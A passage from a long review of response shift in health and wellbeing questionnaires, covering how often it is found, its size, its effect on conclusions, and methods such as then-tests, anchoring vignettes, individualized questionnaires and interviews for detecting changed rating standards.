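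The two percentages differ because a study counts as positive if any one of its tests is positive. A researcher who gives patients a questionnaire on pain, fatigue, mood and social life can test each of these for a change of standard and a change of weight, perhaps at several follow-ups. The studies averaged about 32 tests each. If there were no response shift anywhere and each test had the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 32 independent tests would be

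1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

About four in five studies would then report response shift by chance alone. Chance can't explain all of the findings, since 16.3 percent is over three times the false-alarm rate, but 130 out of 150 is weak evidence that response shift is common.

The average also hides large differences between methods. The table lists the three that matter most here; the total includes several others.

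| Method | Studies | Studies that found response shift | Effects tested | Effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then-test | 82 | 87% | 1,004 | 39% |
| Structural equation models | 44 | 80% | 3,139 | 8% |
| Individualized questionnaires | 12 | 100% | 31 | 74% |
| All methods | 150 | 87% | 4,868 | 16% |

A then-test relies on patients' re-ratings of their earlier state, while structural equation models test for changes in how the answers to different questions relate to each other. These models found recalibration in 16 percent of tests and the other two kinds of shift in under 4 percent. They lower the overall rate because they account for nearly two thirds of all tests, since one model can check every question for every kind of shift. Individualized questionnaires ask patients to name the areas of life that matter most to them, often five. Some researchers count it as reconceptualization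 if a patient names a different area the next time, so it is not surprising that all 12 studies using these questionnaires found some response shift.

In a 2024 follow-up, Sawatzky and colleagues added 23 studies and examined which features of a study predict a positive test. The method was the strongest predictor, followed by the kind of shift the researchers were looking for. The patients' sex, age, illness and treatment explained almost nothing. Whether researchers find response shift therefore depends more on how they look for it than on whom they study, which is a difficulty for a concept that is supposed to describe patients.

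### How large it is

Researchers usually give the size of a shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores differ between people. In the 2023 review, the median recalibration was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and the median for other kinds of response shift rarely exceeded 0.15. If patients' pain ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a recalibration of this size moves the average by about half a point. This is conventionally considered a small effect, but many treatments change patients' ratings by no more than that, so the shift could hide a treatment's benefit or make it look twice as large.

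The published effect sizes may be too high. Sawatzky and colleagues could calculate a size for only 1,130 of the 4,868 effects, and 47.5 percent of those 1,130 were positive findings, compared with about 7 percent of the effects without a known size. The gap is widest for structural equation models, where almost all the sizes come from tests that found a shift. Their median of 0.22 therefore leaves out the thousands of tests that found none. The then-test figures are more complete, with a size for over 90 percent of effects, and their median is also 0.22.

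The reviewers also ignored the direction of each shift, because a higher score is good on some questionnaires and bad on others. Ignoring direction means that random errors no longer cancel. Even if patients' standards never changed, random error would put some then-tests a little above the original rating and others a little below. In a study of 50 patients, these errors alone would typically produce an apparent shift of about 0.1.

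Selective publication may add to this. Researchers who set out to study response shift have more reason to publish a positive result than a negative one, and the reviewers accepted each team's own judgment of whether a shift had occurred. In the 2024 analysis, the estimated chance of a positive test was 27 percent when researchers had collected the data to study response shift and 17 percent when they had reused older data, after adjustment for method and other features. Bias could explain this difference, but planned studies may also be better at detecting real shifts.

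However, these are all group averages, which can hide changes in how individual patients rate themselves. If half the patients in a ward become more lenient and the other half become stricter by the same amount, the average stays the same even though nearly everyone's ratings have changed in meaning. The results vary enough to allow for this. The middle half of the then-test effect sizes ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and some were far larger.

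### How often it changes a conclusion

A real response shift may not change anyone's conclusions. In *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 173 studies of the follow-up and compared the 502 results with enough information before and after allowing for response shift. In 207 of them (41 percent), allowing for it changed the result's statistical significance, its size category, or a decision based on it. Decisions changed in only 12 (2 percent), though most of the studies did not examine decisions.

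One of the 12 came from a study of 74 patients who had knee replacements. Health economists judge an operation by its cost per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. Allowing for response shift lowered that cost by up to $29,167 on one questionnaire and brought the operation below the threshold for good value. In another case, survey ratings from 356 adolescents showed their mood getting worse over a year, but their then-test answers indicated that it had improved.

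The 41 percent should be read with caution, partly because it includes 60 results where the researchers had found no significant response shift. In a study of 35 hospice patients, for example, the patients' earlier ratings did not differ significantly from their later re-ratings of the same period, but only the re-ratings showed a significant change in quality of life. When a result is close to the threshold for significance, a small difference between the two ratings can change whether it is significant. Allowing for response shift also changed 47 percent of the results in then-test studies but only 9 percent in studies with structural equation models. If the then-test overstates response shift, as some researchers suspect, the 41 percent is too high.

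When allowing for response shift changed a result, it usually made the change in patients' scores look larger. Of the 99 results whose significance changed, 75 became significant. On these figures, plain before-and-after ratings miss a change more often than they show a false one.

### What patients describe in interviews

In interviews, researchers can ask people how they arrived at a rating. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 interview studies, all of which reported signs of response shift. The details in these studies are more useful than their agreement, which means little because the review only included studies that had made response shift a main topic.

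In one of the 14, *A "short walk" is longer before radiotherapy than afterwards*, Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues had cancer patients think aloud while answering the same questions before and after radiotherapy. In 44 percent of the 342 pairs of answers they compared, the patient had changed the standard of comparison. Before treatment, most patients compared themselves with how they had been before the cancer. Afterwards, they might compare themselves with how they had been in the first weeks of radiotherapy, with other patients or with people their own age. In 72 percent of the pairs, the patient drew on a different kind of experience.

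These rates are far above the 16 percent of tests that were positive in the quantitative studies. Individual shifts that cancel out in the average could account for some of the gap. But people may also reason differently on any two occasions, whether or not they have been ill, and the interviews had no healthy comparison group to show how much. Topp and colleagues give some reason for this concern. They asked patients with chronic illnesses to rate fixed descriptions of imaginary people at different times, and the ratings changed in no consistent direction. The patients' spoken reasoning did not explain why.

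Interviews can show why a score is misleading. Men treated for prostate cancer readily told Korfage and colleagues about urinary, bowel and sexual problems when asked directly, but left these problems out when rating their general health because they didn't regard them as matters of health. A general health score would therefore miss lasting harm from the treatment. Westerman and colleagues found that 15 of 24 patients with lung cancer gave fatigue scores that did not match what they said about their fatigue in conversation. Some had come to compare themselves with sicker patients. Others seemed to want to appear to be coping, which is not response shift but moves the score in the same direction.

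Like Brickman, Rohn and colleagues studied paralysis. They interviewed 40 people with spinal cord injuries. Nine had found new ways to contribute, such as a new job or a different role in the family, and had changed their idea of a good life to match. This group had the highest average quality-of-life rating, 8.28 out of 10. Others had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment, and some said they were stuck or had given up. The new roles may have improved the nine people's lives, but people who already feel well also find it easier to take on new roles.

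In *Quality of Life and Adaptation in People With Spinal Cord Injury* (2018), Schwartz and colleagues looked for the same thing in a larger group, followed at one, two and five years after injury. They report both recalibration and reconceptualization. Patients' ratings of their physical and mental health became less and less related to their symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for these shifts, physical health still improved slightly, even though patients' ability to move and look after themselves had stopped improving. The patients seem to have really adapted while also changing how they used the questionnaire.

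### Psychological therapy

Psychologists often intend to change a patient's standards, whereas surgery and drugs may change them as a by-product. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients learn to question their interpretations of events, and a therapist may explain that a symptom they find alarming is common and harmless. When patients later fill in a questionnaire about how bad things are, their answers may reflect this change in standards.

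Fokkema, Smits and colleagues (2013), in *Response shifts in mental health interventions*, re-analysed an American trial comparing psychotherapy with medication for depression. They used patients' answers to the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire on symptoms such as sadness, guilt and tiredness. At the same level of depression, patients reported more symptoms after treatment than before it. Their answers also contained less random error after treatment. Both effects were clearer in patients who had received psychotherapy. The researchers concluded that patients had become better at judging their own depression.

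If this is right, the plain scores understate how much the therapy helped, as the self-ratings did in Howard's study of helping skills. But part of the pattern may have another cause. Such trials admit only people whose depression is above some minimum, so patients are more alike at the start than at the end, when some have recovered and others haven't. Greater variety among patients makes answers to different questions correlate more strongly, even if nobody judges themselves more accurately. This would not explain why the effect was clearer after psychotherapy, unless those patients also differed more in how far they recovered.

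In other studies, response shift had the opposite effect or did not change the conclusion. Wu found that recalibration made cognitive behavioural therapy look more effective than it was among depressed young adolescents treated by school counsellors. In *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* (2019), Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues followed 206 psychiatric outpatients who received therapy, medication or both. They found changes in the weight and meaning of several symptoms, but these did not alter the estimated benefit.

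None of these studies had an untreated group, so the shifts might have happened without therapy. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, addressed this by re-analysing four trials in which some patients did not receive the therapy. They expected response shift to occur only in the treated groups and to change the results substantially.

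Two of the trials tested the same five-session online therapy for insomnia, and their results matched the first expectation. Treated patients' ratings of "difficulty staying asleep" fell 0.75 standard deviations more than their other answers could account for, while untreated patients showed no significant shift. The researchers interpreted this as recalibration, meaning that patients more readily said they had little difficulty after therapy. Adjusting for it reduced the overall benefit from 1.92 to 1.75 standard deviations, which is still very large.

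But the therapy included sleep restriction, in which patients spend less time in bed so that they are asleep for more of that time. This probably helps more with staying asleep than with, for example, worry about sleep. The statistical model detects that one answer improved more than the rest, but that could have happened either because patients rated that problem more leniently or because the therapy treated it best.

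In the trial for cancer survivors, group therapy aimed to strengthen their sense of meaning. Survivors' relationship with God or a higher order became more closely tied to their overall sense of meaning if they had the therapy, and less closely tied if they did not. In the trial for people with diabetes and depressive symptoms, low mood became a less central part of depression in both groups, so therapy was probably not the only cause. Neither shift changed the estimated benefit of therapy much. The researchers left out patients who had attended too few sessions, which removed more than half of the treated group in the diabetes trial. Patients who stay with a therapy may differ from those who leave, so the groups being compared are no longer fully randomized.

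The clearest contrast between treated and untreated patients comes from Müller and colleagues (2023), as described in the 2026 review. They re-analysed three trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for severe fatigue, in people with chronic fatigue syndrome, cancer and diabetes. In each trial, they found one change in how much a particular aspect counted towards fatigue, and only in the treated group. The therapy's benefit was about the same size whether or not they accounted for the shift.

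The 2024 analysis estimated an average shift of 0.38 standard deviations in studies of psychological interventions, 0.28 in studies of medical interventions, and 0.26 in studies with no clear intervention. This order would be expected if therapy changes people's standards more than medical treatment does, but the margins of error overlap.

### Depression and anxiety questionnaires in everyday care

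Clinics often track patients with two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Patients report how often they have had problems such as poor sleep or uncontrollable worry over the past two weeks. To compare totals over time, a clinic needs measurement invariance, meaning the questions relate to depression or anxiety in the same way each time patients answer them.

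Ong, Pierce and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7*, tested whether scores on these two questionnaires mean the same thing before and after treatment. They studied 4,323 patients in a partial hospital programme, which provides intensive treatment by day and sends people home at night. Neither questionnaire passed a strict test or one that tolerates small differences, so the same drop in total score might not mean the same improvement for everyone.

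Two other large studies had different results. *On Dimensionality, Measurement Invariance, and Suitability of Sum Scores* reports that both questionnaires passed a strict test over ten therapy sessions in a sample of 22,362 psychotherapy patients. In *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies*, Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues (2021) studied 2,218 patients with anxiety, who filled in the GAD-7, and 3,922 with depression, who filled in the Beck inventory. The researchers concluded that any differences over time were small enough to ignore. Testing the size of the differences makes sense in a large sample, where even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

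The settings may explain some of the disagreement. People in a day hospital are usually more ill than people in weekly or online therapy, and their treatment is more intensive. The Beck inventory also failed a test of this kind among the adolescent inpatients in *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment*. But a failed test does not show that treatment changed the patients' standards. Recovery can alter how symptoms correlate, and so can a change of surroundings, since a question about sleep or appetite may mean something different on a ward than at home. Tens of thousands of people have gone through therapy without a noticeable shift in how they answer, which is good evidence that conversation aimed at changing someone's outlook need not make their ratings before and after incomparable.

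### Mistaking a changed standard for the reason a treatment worked

Researchers also want to know why a treatment works. Suppose a therapy teaches coping skills and its patients become less depressed. To find out whether better coping was responsible, researchers measure coping skills too, usually by asking patients to rate themselves. Coping skill is then a mediator, a step between the therapy and the result.

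If the therapy raises coping skill by a points, and each extra point relieves depression by b, then the benefit through coping is ab. If the benefit that arises in other ways is d, the total is d + ab.

Now suppose that therapy also changes how patients rate their coping. If every treated patient's self-rating moves by r for this reason, the researchers will measure the therapy's effect on coping as a + r instead of a. They will then calculate

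benefit through coping = (a + r) × b,

other benefit = d − rb.

The error in the benefit credited to coping cancels the error in the rest, so the total is still correct and doesn't reveal either error. Suppose a therapy raises coping by 2 points, each of which brings 1.5 points of relief, and adds 1 point of relief in other ways. The total is 4 points of relief, 3 of them from coping. If patients also become stricter judges of their coping and rate it 2 points lower than they would have before, their coping ratings show no improvement. The researchers would conclude that the therapy works but not by improving coping, and might drop the coping lessons that produced most of the relief.

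The reverse can also happen. If coping has not changed but therapy has taught patients to rate themselves 2 points more favourably, the same calculation attributes to coping 3 points of relief that came from something else.

Georgeson, Valente and Gonzalez (2021) used simulated data, in which they knew the true effects, in *Evaluating Response Shift in Statistical Mediation Analysis*. They showed that recalibration of the mediator can bias the estimate and can make researchers find a pathway that does not exist or miss one that does. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, though it does protect the estimate of the total benefit as long as treatment has not also changed the standard patients use to rate their depression.

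## Detecting changed standards by asking people

When a person rates their present wellbeing at two different times, the ratings alone cannot show whether their standard changed in between. To find out, researchers can also ask people to rate their past again, rate something that has stayed the same, or explain how they arrive at a number. Each method is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, which is most often about memory.

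### The then-test

The then-test, which Howard used in the dogmatism workshop, is still the most common method. At follow-up, patients first rate how they are now (the posttest). They then answer the same questions about how they were before treatment, judging that earlier state afresh. Because patients give both ratings in one sitting, researchers assume that they use the same standard for both. Two subtractions follow:

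recalibration = pretest − then-test

adjusted change = posttest − then-test

The recalibration figure compares two ratings of the same state, one made with the old standard and one with the new. The adjusted change compares ratings of two different states, both made with the new standard.

Machuca, Vettore and Robinson (2020), in *How peoples’ ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?*, applied this to patients at a dental hospital in Sheffield. The patients answered 19 questions about how often their mouths caused them trouble. The total runs from 0 to 76, and a high score is bad. The average was 36.4 before the final restoration and 12.6 at a check-up three to six months after treatment. At the check-up, patients rated their earlier state at 32.4. So

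plain change = 12.6 − 36.4 = −23.8

recalibration = 36.4 − 32.4 = 4.0

adjusted change = 12.6 − 32.4 = −19.8

By their later standard, the patients had been slightly less badly off than they first said, and the treatment brought them about 20 points of relief instead of 24. That is still more than twice the 9 points that researchers regard as the smallest benefit patients notice. Kimura and colleagues had found a shift in the opposite direction for the same kind of treatment, and allowing for it made the estimated benefit four times as large.

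The average shift was 4 points, but individual shifts had a standard deviation of 15.3 points, so many patients must have rated their earlier state as worse in retrospect than they did at the time. Some of that spread is the ordinary inconsistency that appears when people answer the same question twice. But *Critical examination of current response shift methods* points out that a then-test analysed by group averages works only if most people shift in the same direction.

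The study also asked patients to rate the overall health of their mouths, from "excellent" to "very poor", and their answers give more reason for caution. Before treatment, 12 of 126 patients chose one of the two lowest ratings. When patients later rated how their mouths had been before treatment, 29 of 98 did. They therefore remembered their past health as worse on this question but better on the questionnaire, and a single change of standard is unlikely to explain both. Perhaps patients forgot how often their teeth had bothered them once the trouble stopped, and also judged their old mouths more harshly in comparison with their improved ones. In that case, the 4 points on the questionnaire would be a memory error rather than a recalibration.

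### Other reasons for a different answer

Blome and Augustin (2016), in *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing*, show that the estimated effect depends on how researchers interpret the gap between pretest and then-test. Many research teams attribute the gap to recalibration and accept the adjusted change as the true effect, while others attribute it to poor memory and accept the unadjusted change. The then-test alone cannot establish which interpretation is right.

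Memory can also err systematically. People who can't recall how they were may infer it from a belief about how things usually develop, which psychologists call an implicit theory of change. Fabian describes an experiment by Ross, who put students through a study skills course. Objective tests showed that the course had no effect, and the students' own ratings didn't change either. A student who rated themselves 6 out of 10 at the start did so again at the end, but by then remembered having started at 4, because they assumed that a study skills course improves study skills.

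The then-test formulas give a recalibration of 6 − 4 = 2 and an adjusted improvement of 6 − 4 = 2. From these results, a researcher would wrongly conclude both that the students had improved and that they had become stricter judges of themselves. The plain ratings in Howard's course on helping skills were also flat, but the judges who rated the interviews in that course found real improvement. Researchers needed the judges' ratings and the objective tests to tell the two courses apart.

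Another possibility is effort justification, the tendency to believe that what we worked or suffered for was worth it. A patient who has sat through months of dental surgery can make it seem worthwhile by remembering their mouth as worse than it was. Social desirability, the wish to give an answer that others will approve of, may have the same effect when the clinic that provided the treatment also hands out the questionnaire. All of these influences make the past look worse and the treatment better. They might explain why the Sheffield patients judged their past more harshly in hindsight on the overall question, but not why they judged it more mildly on the 19 questions.

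Asking people about the past may even change their answers about the present. Blome and Augustin cite a randomized study by Nolte and colleagues, which found that including then-test questions changed people's posttest answers. The breast cancer study *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life* therefore had half of its patients answer the then-test first and the other half answer the posttest first. The researchers did not analyse the two groups separately, because earlier work had found that the order made little difference.

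Fabian thinks wellbeing researchers are too quick to dismiss then-test results on these grounds. He argues that people who pursue goals need some theory of how their lives develop and may build it into the scale itself, so that 6 stands for graduating, 7 for getting married and 8 for buying a house. He wants to separate mistaken theories, such as that of Ross's students, from those that give a person a framework for judging their life. This is a fair point about what a rating means, but the subtraction needs an accurate rating of the earlier state, and people with such a framework can still misremember how they felt three years ago.

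A control group removes the effect of forgetting if treated and untreated patients forget at the same rate, because forgetting then cancels out of the difference between their gaps. Beliefs about the treatment can still affect that difference, since only treated patients expect to have benefited. Anything that keeps assuring people of their progress, whether a therapist, a course or an AI coaching app, can create such a belief in the treated group alone.

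### Testing memory separately

Some researchers have tried to measure the memory error and subtract it. In a recall test, patients say which answer they gave last time, in addition to rating their earlier state afresh in the then-test. Suppose a patient first rated her fatigue 8, now thinks she answered 7, and gives 5 in the then-test. Of the 3-point gap, 1 point counts as faulty memory and 2 as recalibration. Blome and Augustin doubt that this works, because few people remember a number they ticked months ago. Patients are more likely to remember roughly how tired they were and work out what they must have answered, using the scale as they understand it now. The change of standard would then affect the recall test too, and the calculation would count that effect as forgetting.

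Schwartz and colleagues instead asked patients with multiple sclerosis to recall a fact, such as whether they had used walking aids. Such questions leave little room for a changed standard, so they treated wrong answers as a measure of memory error. They subtracted this error from the gap in ratings of inner experiences such as fatigue. The calculation assumes that people remember feelings as well as they remember facts. Blome and Augustin think it likely that people find it harder to recall how good their wellbeing was than whether they used a walking stick, though they knew of no test of this.

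Prati and Senik's correction of national happiness data assumes that the average recall error does not grow with time. They tested this assumption using income, which people report on a scale nobody can reinterpret. In March 2025 they asked 557 members of a British online panel which of 17 brackets, from under £500 to over £8,000, their monthly income had fallen into one year and two years earlier. They then compared these answers with the ones the same people had given at the time. The average error was practically the same for both years, and the difference of 0.03 brackets could easily be chance.

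This result means that the average error in remembered income was about as large after two years as after one, not that people remember their income accurately. Individual errors may still spread further apart with time, as Prati and Senik's model allows, so the result supports corrections to national averages more than corrections to one person's rating. The result is also imprecise. Based on the reported p-value, a true difference of up to about 0.15 brackets would fit the data, and the whole memory correction that they apply to life satisfaction is only 0.12 points. The experiment did not cover the five-year gaps in the American data.

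In the German panel, the satisfaction that people remembered from a year earlier correlated only 0.5 with the rating they had given at the time, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Fabian notes that rescaling or poor memory could produce this pattern. But he also reports that when people rate their present life satisfaction twice, between a day and two weeks apart, the two ratings correlate only 0.5 to 0.7. Much of the mismatch after a year may therefore be the kind of inconsistency that appears within days, before people have had time to forget or change their standard.

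### Unemployment and widowhood

Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, used data from a British panel whose respondents rated their life satisfaction each year. In some years, they also said whether they were more, less or about as satisfied as a year earlier. This method is less demanding because respondents have to remember only the direction of any change.

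Suppose two men both rate their lives 6 this year, as they did last year. One has kept his job and says he is about as satisfied as before. The other has lost his job and says he is less satisfied. For the second man, a 6 now seems to stand for a worse life. One such case could be a mistake, but if many people who lose their jobs show the same mismatch, unemployment has probably made them more generous in their ratings.

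Kaiser found that things that change people's satisfaction usually also change how they use the scale, in the same direction, and that unemployment and widowhood have particularly strong effects. Plain ratings would therefore understate the harm these events do. But the shifts were generally too small to make a harmful event look harmless or to change whether an effect was statistically significant.

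Plant cites unemployment as evidence against rescaling, because ratings recover little after people lose their jobs. Kaiser estimates that people do rescale after losing a job, but not by enough to hide the loss. The method still shares a weakness with the then-test. A man who has lost his job may report being less satisfied than last year because he infers that he must be less satisfied.

### Rating something that has not changed

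Researchers can avoid relying on memory by having people rate something fixed. An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person or a state of health, such as "Anna is 50, has a steady job, suffers from back pain on most days and sees her children once a month." Respondents rate Anna's life each time they rate their own. If someone gives Anna a 6 one year and a 5 the next, they have presumably become stricter, because the description is the same. If they rated their own life 7 both times, and the one-point shift applies across the whole scale, the second 7 corresponds to an 8 on the old scale. A second vignette about a much better or worse life would help to show whether the shift is the same across the scale.

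The method assumes that people judge Anna by the standard they apply to themselves and that they keep the same idea of what her life is like, but illness can change that idea. Korfage and colleagues had men with prostate cancer rate descriptions of health that included urinary, bowel and erectile problems, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". A man who becomes incontinent after treatment and finds that he can live with it might then rate an incontinent patient in a vignette higher than before. He may still mean the same thing by "very bad" but have learned something about incontinence. Korfage's team interpreted changes in the ratings mainly as reprioritization, while Blome and Augustin note that recalibration could also cause them.

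Vignettes have mostly been used to compare different people at one time. Fabian describes a study of ten European countries by Angelini and colleagues, in which Denmark fell from first to fifth in life satisfaction after a vignette correction. Kapteyn and colleagues found that a difference in income satisfaction between Americans and the Dutch disappeared after such a correction. These results are good evidence that groups use scales differently, but they do not show that anyone's scale changes over time.

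Calibration questions extend the idea to things unrelated to wellbeing. Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) developed them because most research assumes that all respondents use a scale in the same way. Everyone rates the same thing, so differences between their answers reveal differences in how they use scales. For example, people might rate the darkness of the same grey square from 0 to 100. Someone who avoids extreme numbers when rating the square probably also avoids them when rating their life, and researchers can adjust for this.

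Prati and Senik point out that this method is meant for differences between people, not changes over time. Repeating the questions could show that someone had become more cautious with numbers in general. It would probably miss the kind of change that Tongans underwent after moving to New Zealand, since there is no reason to expect a new idea of what counts as rich to change how dark a square looks.

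### Asking what matters

The methods described so far are mainly for detecting recalibration. To detect a change in priorities, researchers can ask about priorities directly. In the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL), respondents name the five areas of life that matter most to them and rate how each is going. They then divide 100 points among the areas by importance, using a disc that works like an adjustable pie chart. The overall score is the average of the ratings, weighted by these points.

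Suppose a woman rates her health 50 out of 100 and her family life 80, and divides 100 points among areas of her life by importance, giving health 40 and family 20. Together these two areas contribute 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 36 to her overall score. A year later her ratings are the same, but she has swapped the two weights, so the areas contribute 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. Her overall score has risen by 6 although nothing she rated has improved. Because she stated her weights both times, a researcher can see that the change in weights caused the rise.

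*Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes a flaw in the weights. They must add up to 100, so if health loses 20 points, other areas have to gain 20 between them, even if they matter no more to the respondent than before. Researchers also have to decide when a new list of areas reflects a new idea of quality of life. A respondent may leave out "sleep" because she forgot she named it last time, because her sleep has improved and no longer concerns her, or because she now counts it under "health". The SEIQoL cannot detect recalibration unless researchers combine it with another method, such as the then-test.

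The Patient-Generated Index, another questionnaire in which patients choose the areas of life themselves, has similar problems. *Response shifting* summarizes a study by Ahmed and colleagues in which people recovering from a stroke completed the index 6 and 24 weeks after it. In interviews, 13 of 46 said things that the researchers classed as response shift. Six of the 13 named fewer areas the second time, and the other seven named entirely different ones. But some patients forgot to mention changes, and others described the same problem in different words the second time, which can look like a new area.

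Researchers use appraisal questionnaires to ask people how they arrived at their answers. The Quality of Life Appraisal Profile, which follows Rapkin and Schwartz's account of how people answer quality-of-life questions, covers topics such as goals, concerns and health worries. Researchers use it to apply the 2004 definition, which starts from the gap between predicted and reported change. If a patient is predicted to report a fall of 10 points but reports a fall of 2, the gap is 8 points. The researchers then test whether patients with larger gaps also changed more in how they appraise their lives, and attribute the part of the gap associated with those changes to response shift.

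The result is one overall effect, which researchers have not been able to divide into the three kinds of response shift. A more serious difficulty is that some of the questions concern mood and worry, which most people consider part of quality of life. A patient who has cheered up for any reason will report fewer worries and a better quality of life than predicted. The analysis would then count a real improvement as a change in how she judges her quality of life.

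Blome and Augustin would not correct for changed priorities when the aim is to measure how people feel. They propose questionnaires that ask how often someone felt, for example, irritable or enthusiastic. A patient who used to get her enthusiasm from sport and now gets it from her grandchildren has new priorities, but her answers remain comparable, because "feeling good is still feeling good". On this view, only recalibration distorts the measure. The argument is convincing for questions about emotions, but it doesn't apply to "How satisfied are you with your life?", because people can answer that only by deciding what matters to them.

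### Interviews

The most direct approach is to ask people whether they have changed. Hinz and colleagues asked people with urologic cancers how much their idea of health had changed over the past three months. In longer interviews, researchers ask whether the person would have given the same rating at the time, or whether a "good day" means something different now. Beeken and colleagues asked 28 patients such questions after stem cell transplants. Fifteen appeared to have changed their standard for a good quality of life, and some of them said their quality of life was good for their age or considering what they had been through. Sixteen said their priorities had changed, with work, money and a tidy home now mattering less and family and friends more.

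These changes are plausible, but the questions encourage people to report them. Someone who has survived a transplant may find it odd to tell an interviewer that nothing has become more important. People also have to notice a change before they can report it, and most of the patients in Beeken's study could not say clearly whether their definition of quality of life had changed.

In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) examined more closely how people use the numbers. They interviewed 100 UK residents for 30 to 60 minutes each. Participants rated their life satisfaction and explained the rating, then described what 0 and 10 meant to them and what would move them up or down a point.

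One woman with severe long COVID rated her life 7. She could work part-time again and walk her dog for 20 minutes. An 8 would mean working full-time and walking the dog up a hill, a 9 would mean being able to run, and a 10 would mean running a local half marathon. She thought she would have said "7 or 8" in 2019 too. But she regularly ran half marathons then, and her 9 and 10 had to do with finishing her PhD. She called the two scales "totally different" and said that her life was now much less satisfying.

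This is stronger evidence than a then-test because she tied the numbers to things others could check. If she ran half marathons in 2019 and said 7 or 8, the same achievement cannot have been her 10 then. However, she described the 2019 scale from memory, knowing what she had lost since.

Other interviews revealed problems that a then-test would miss. Many people treated 8 as the practical top of the scale because they thought life could always be better. If their lives improve further, they may keep saying 8 even though it now stands for a better life. About 38 percent had rated their present life, but 12 percent had rated their whole life, which was especially common among older people. Some of them said they would give a lower number for the present alone. A person who switches from rating their present life to rating their whole life as they age undergoes a reconceptualization that keeps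 their rating up while their health declines.

The later version of the study, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, also reports that people rarely describe the steps of their scale as equal. This complicates every method that subtracts one rating from another, since the step from 6 to 7 may represent a smaller difference in satisfaction than the step from 8 to 9. But people's explanations don't always show how they chose their rating. One participant realized during the interview that he had not mentioned his health and concluded that he must have taken it for granted. Fabian and colleagues also saw signs that some people made up reasons for their rating after choosing it.

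### Writing the scale down

The woman with long COVID had to reconstruct her old scale because nobody had recorded it. An obvious remedy is to have people write down what the numbers mean when they first use them. Visser, Oort and Sprangers tried this for the two ends of the scale, in a method called anchor recalibration. Patients described the best and worst quality of life they could imagine, did so again at follow-up, and then placed their old descriptions on their new scale. If the old worst now falls at W and the old best at B on a scale from 0 to 10, an old rating X becomes

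W + X × (B − W) / 10.

If a patient first rated himself 6, and now thinks his old "best" is worth only 8 and his old "worst" is still 0, his 6 becomes 4.8. But patients struggled to say whether their two sets of descriptions matched, or in which direction they differed. Machuca and colleagues used a similar ladder with dental patients and found almost no recalibration, as the average pre-treatment rating rose only from 6.2 to 6.4 after conversion. However, 121 patients completed the ladder at the start and only 45 at follow-up, so the averages may describe different people.

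Blome and Augustin suggested a version that doesn't ask people to make the comparison themselves. Patients would describe every point of the scale in their own words. At follow-up, they would first answer as usual, then read their old descriptions and answer again using those. The difference between the two answers would be the recalibration. In *Measuring Scale Norming in Longitudinal Life Satisfaction Reporting*, Fabian (2021) later proposed something similar for life satisfaction surveys, with up to 280 characters for each point. People would see their descriptions again in each later survey, to track whether their satisfaction is changing or only their scale.

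Suppose the woman with long COVID had written such descriptions in 2019. Reading them now, she might rate her present life 3 on her old scale and 7 on her new one, a recalibration of 4 points. In a then-test, people must remember a past state to rate it by their present standard. Written descriptions let them use their past standard to rate their present state, which they know firsthand.

Blome and Augustin think the method is feasible only for short questionnaires, because a scale from 0 to 10 has eleven points to describe. Fabian and colleagues had 23 psychology students describe each point in a class exercise, but very few of their interviewees had a distinct life in mind for every number. Most people would have to invent some of the descriptions, and might not use them when they next choose an answer. Seeing their old descriptions might also lead people to keep to them, which would make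 their use of the scale more consistent but hide how much it changes when nobody intervenes.

The descriptions also tend to list circumstances, while the scale is supposed to measure satisfaction. One interviewee rated their life at 8 or 9 even though it was not at all the life they had wanted when they were younger. If they had described an 8 back then as the life they wanted, their present life would get a low rating by that description. The method would show a large recalibration, even though they may be just as satisfied with different things. To tell the two apart, an interviewer would have to ask whether the old 8 and the new 8 feel equally good, and the answer would again depend on memory.

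| Method | Kind of shift it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Then-test | Recalibration | Faulty memory and beliefs about change produce the same gap |
| Then-test with a recall test or factual questions | Recalibration, with memory error subtracted | People may reconstruct old answers by their new standard, or remember facts better than feelings |
| "More or less satisfied than a year ago?" | Change in scale use after particular events | People may infer the direction of change from their circumstances |
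| Anchoring vignettes | Recalibration or reprioritization | People may change their minds about the state described |
| Calibration questions | General differences in how people use numbers | Likely to miss a new standard that applies only to wellbeing |
| SEIQoL and Patient-Generated Index | Reprioritization and reconceptualization | Forgetting or rewording an area looks like a change |
| Appraisal questionnaires | An overall effect, not divided into kinds | Some questions overlap with quality of life itself |
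| Interviews | All three kinds | People may not notice a change, or may supply one because the interviewer asks |
| Written descriptions of the scale | Recalibration | Laborious, and new priorities can look like a new standard |

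## Detecting changed standards from patterns in the data

Then-tests, vignettes and interviews require questions that ordinary questionnaires leave out, but statistical methods need only the answers people already gave, so researchers can apply them to trials and surveys that ended years ago. Most of these methods compare answers to several questions about the same thing. If a patient's ratings of nausea, pain and fatigue usually rise and fall together, and the nausea rating drops while the others stay the same, either the nausea has eased or the patient has begun to rate it differently.

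### Oort's structural equation approach

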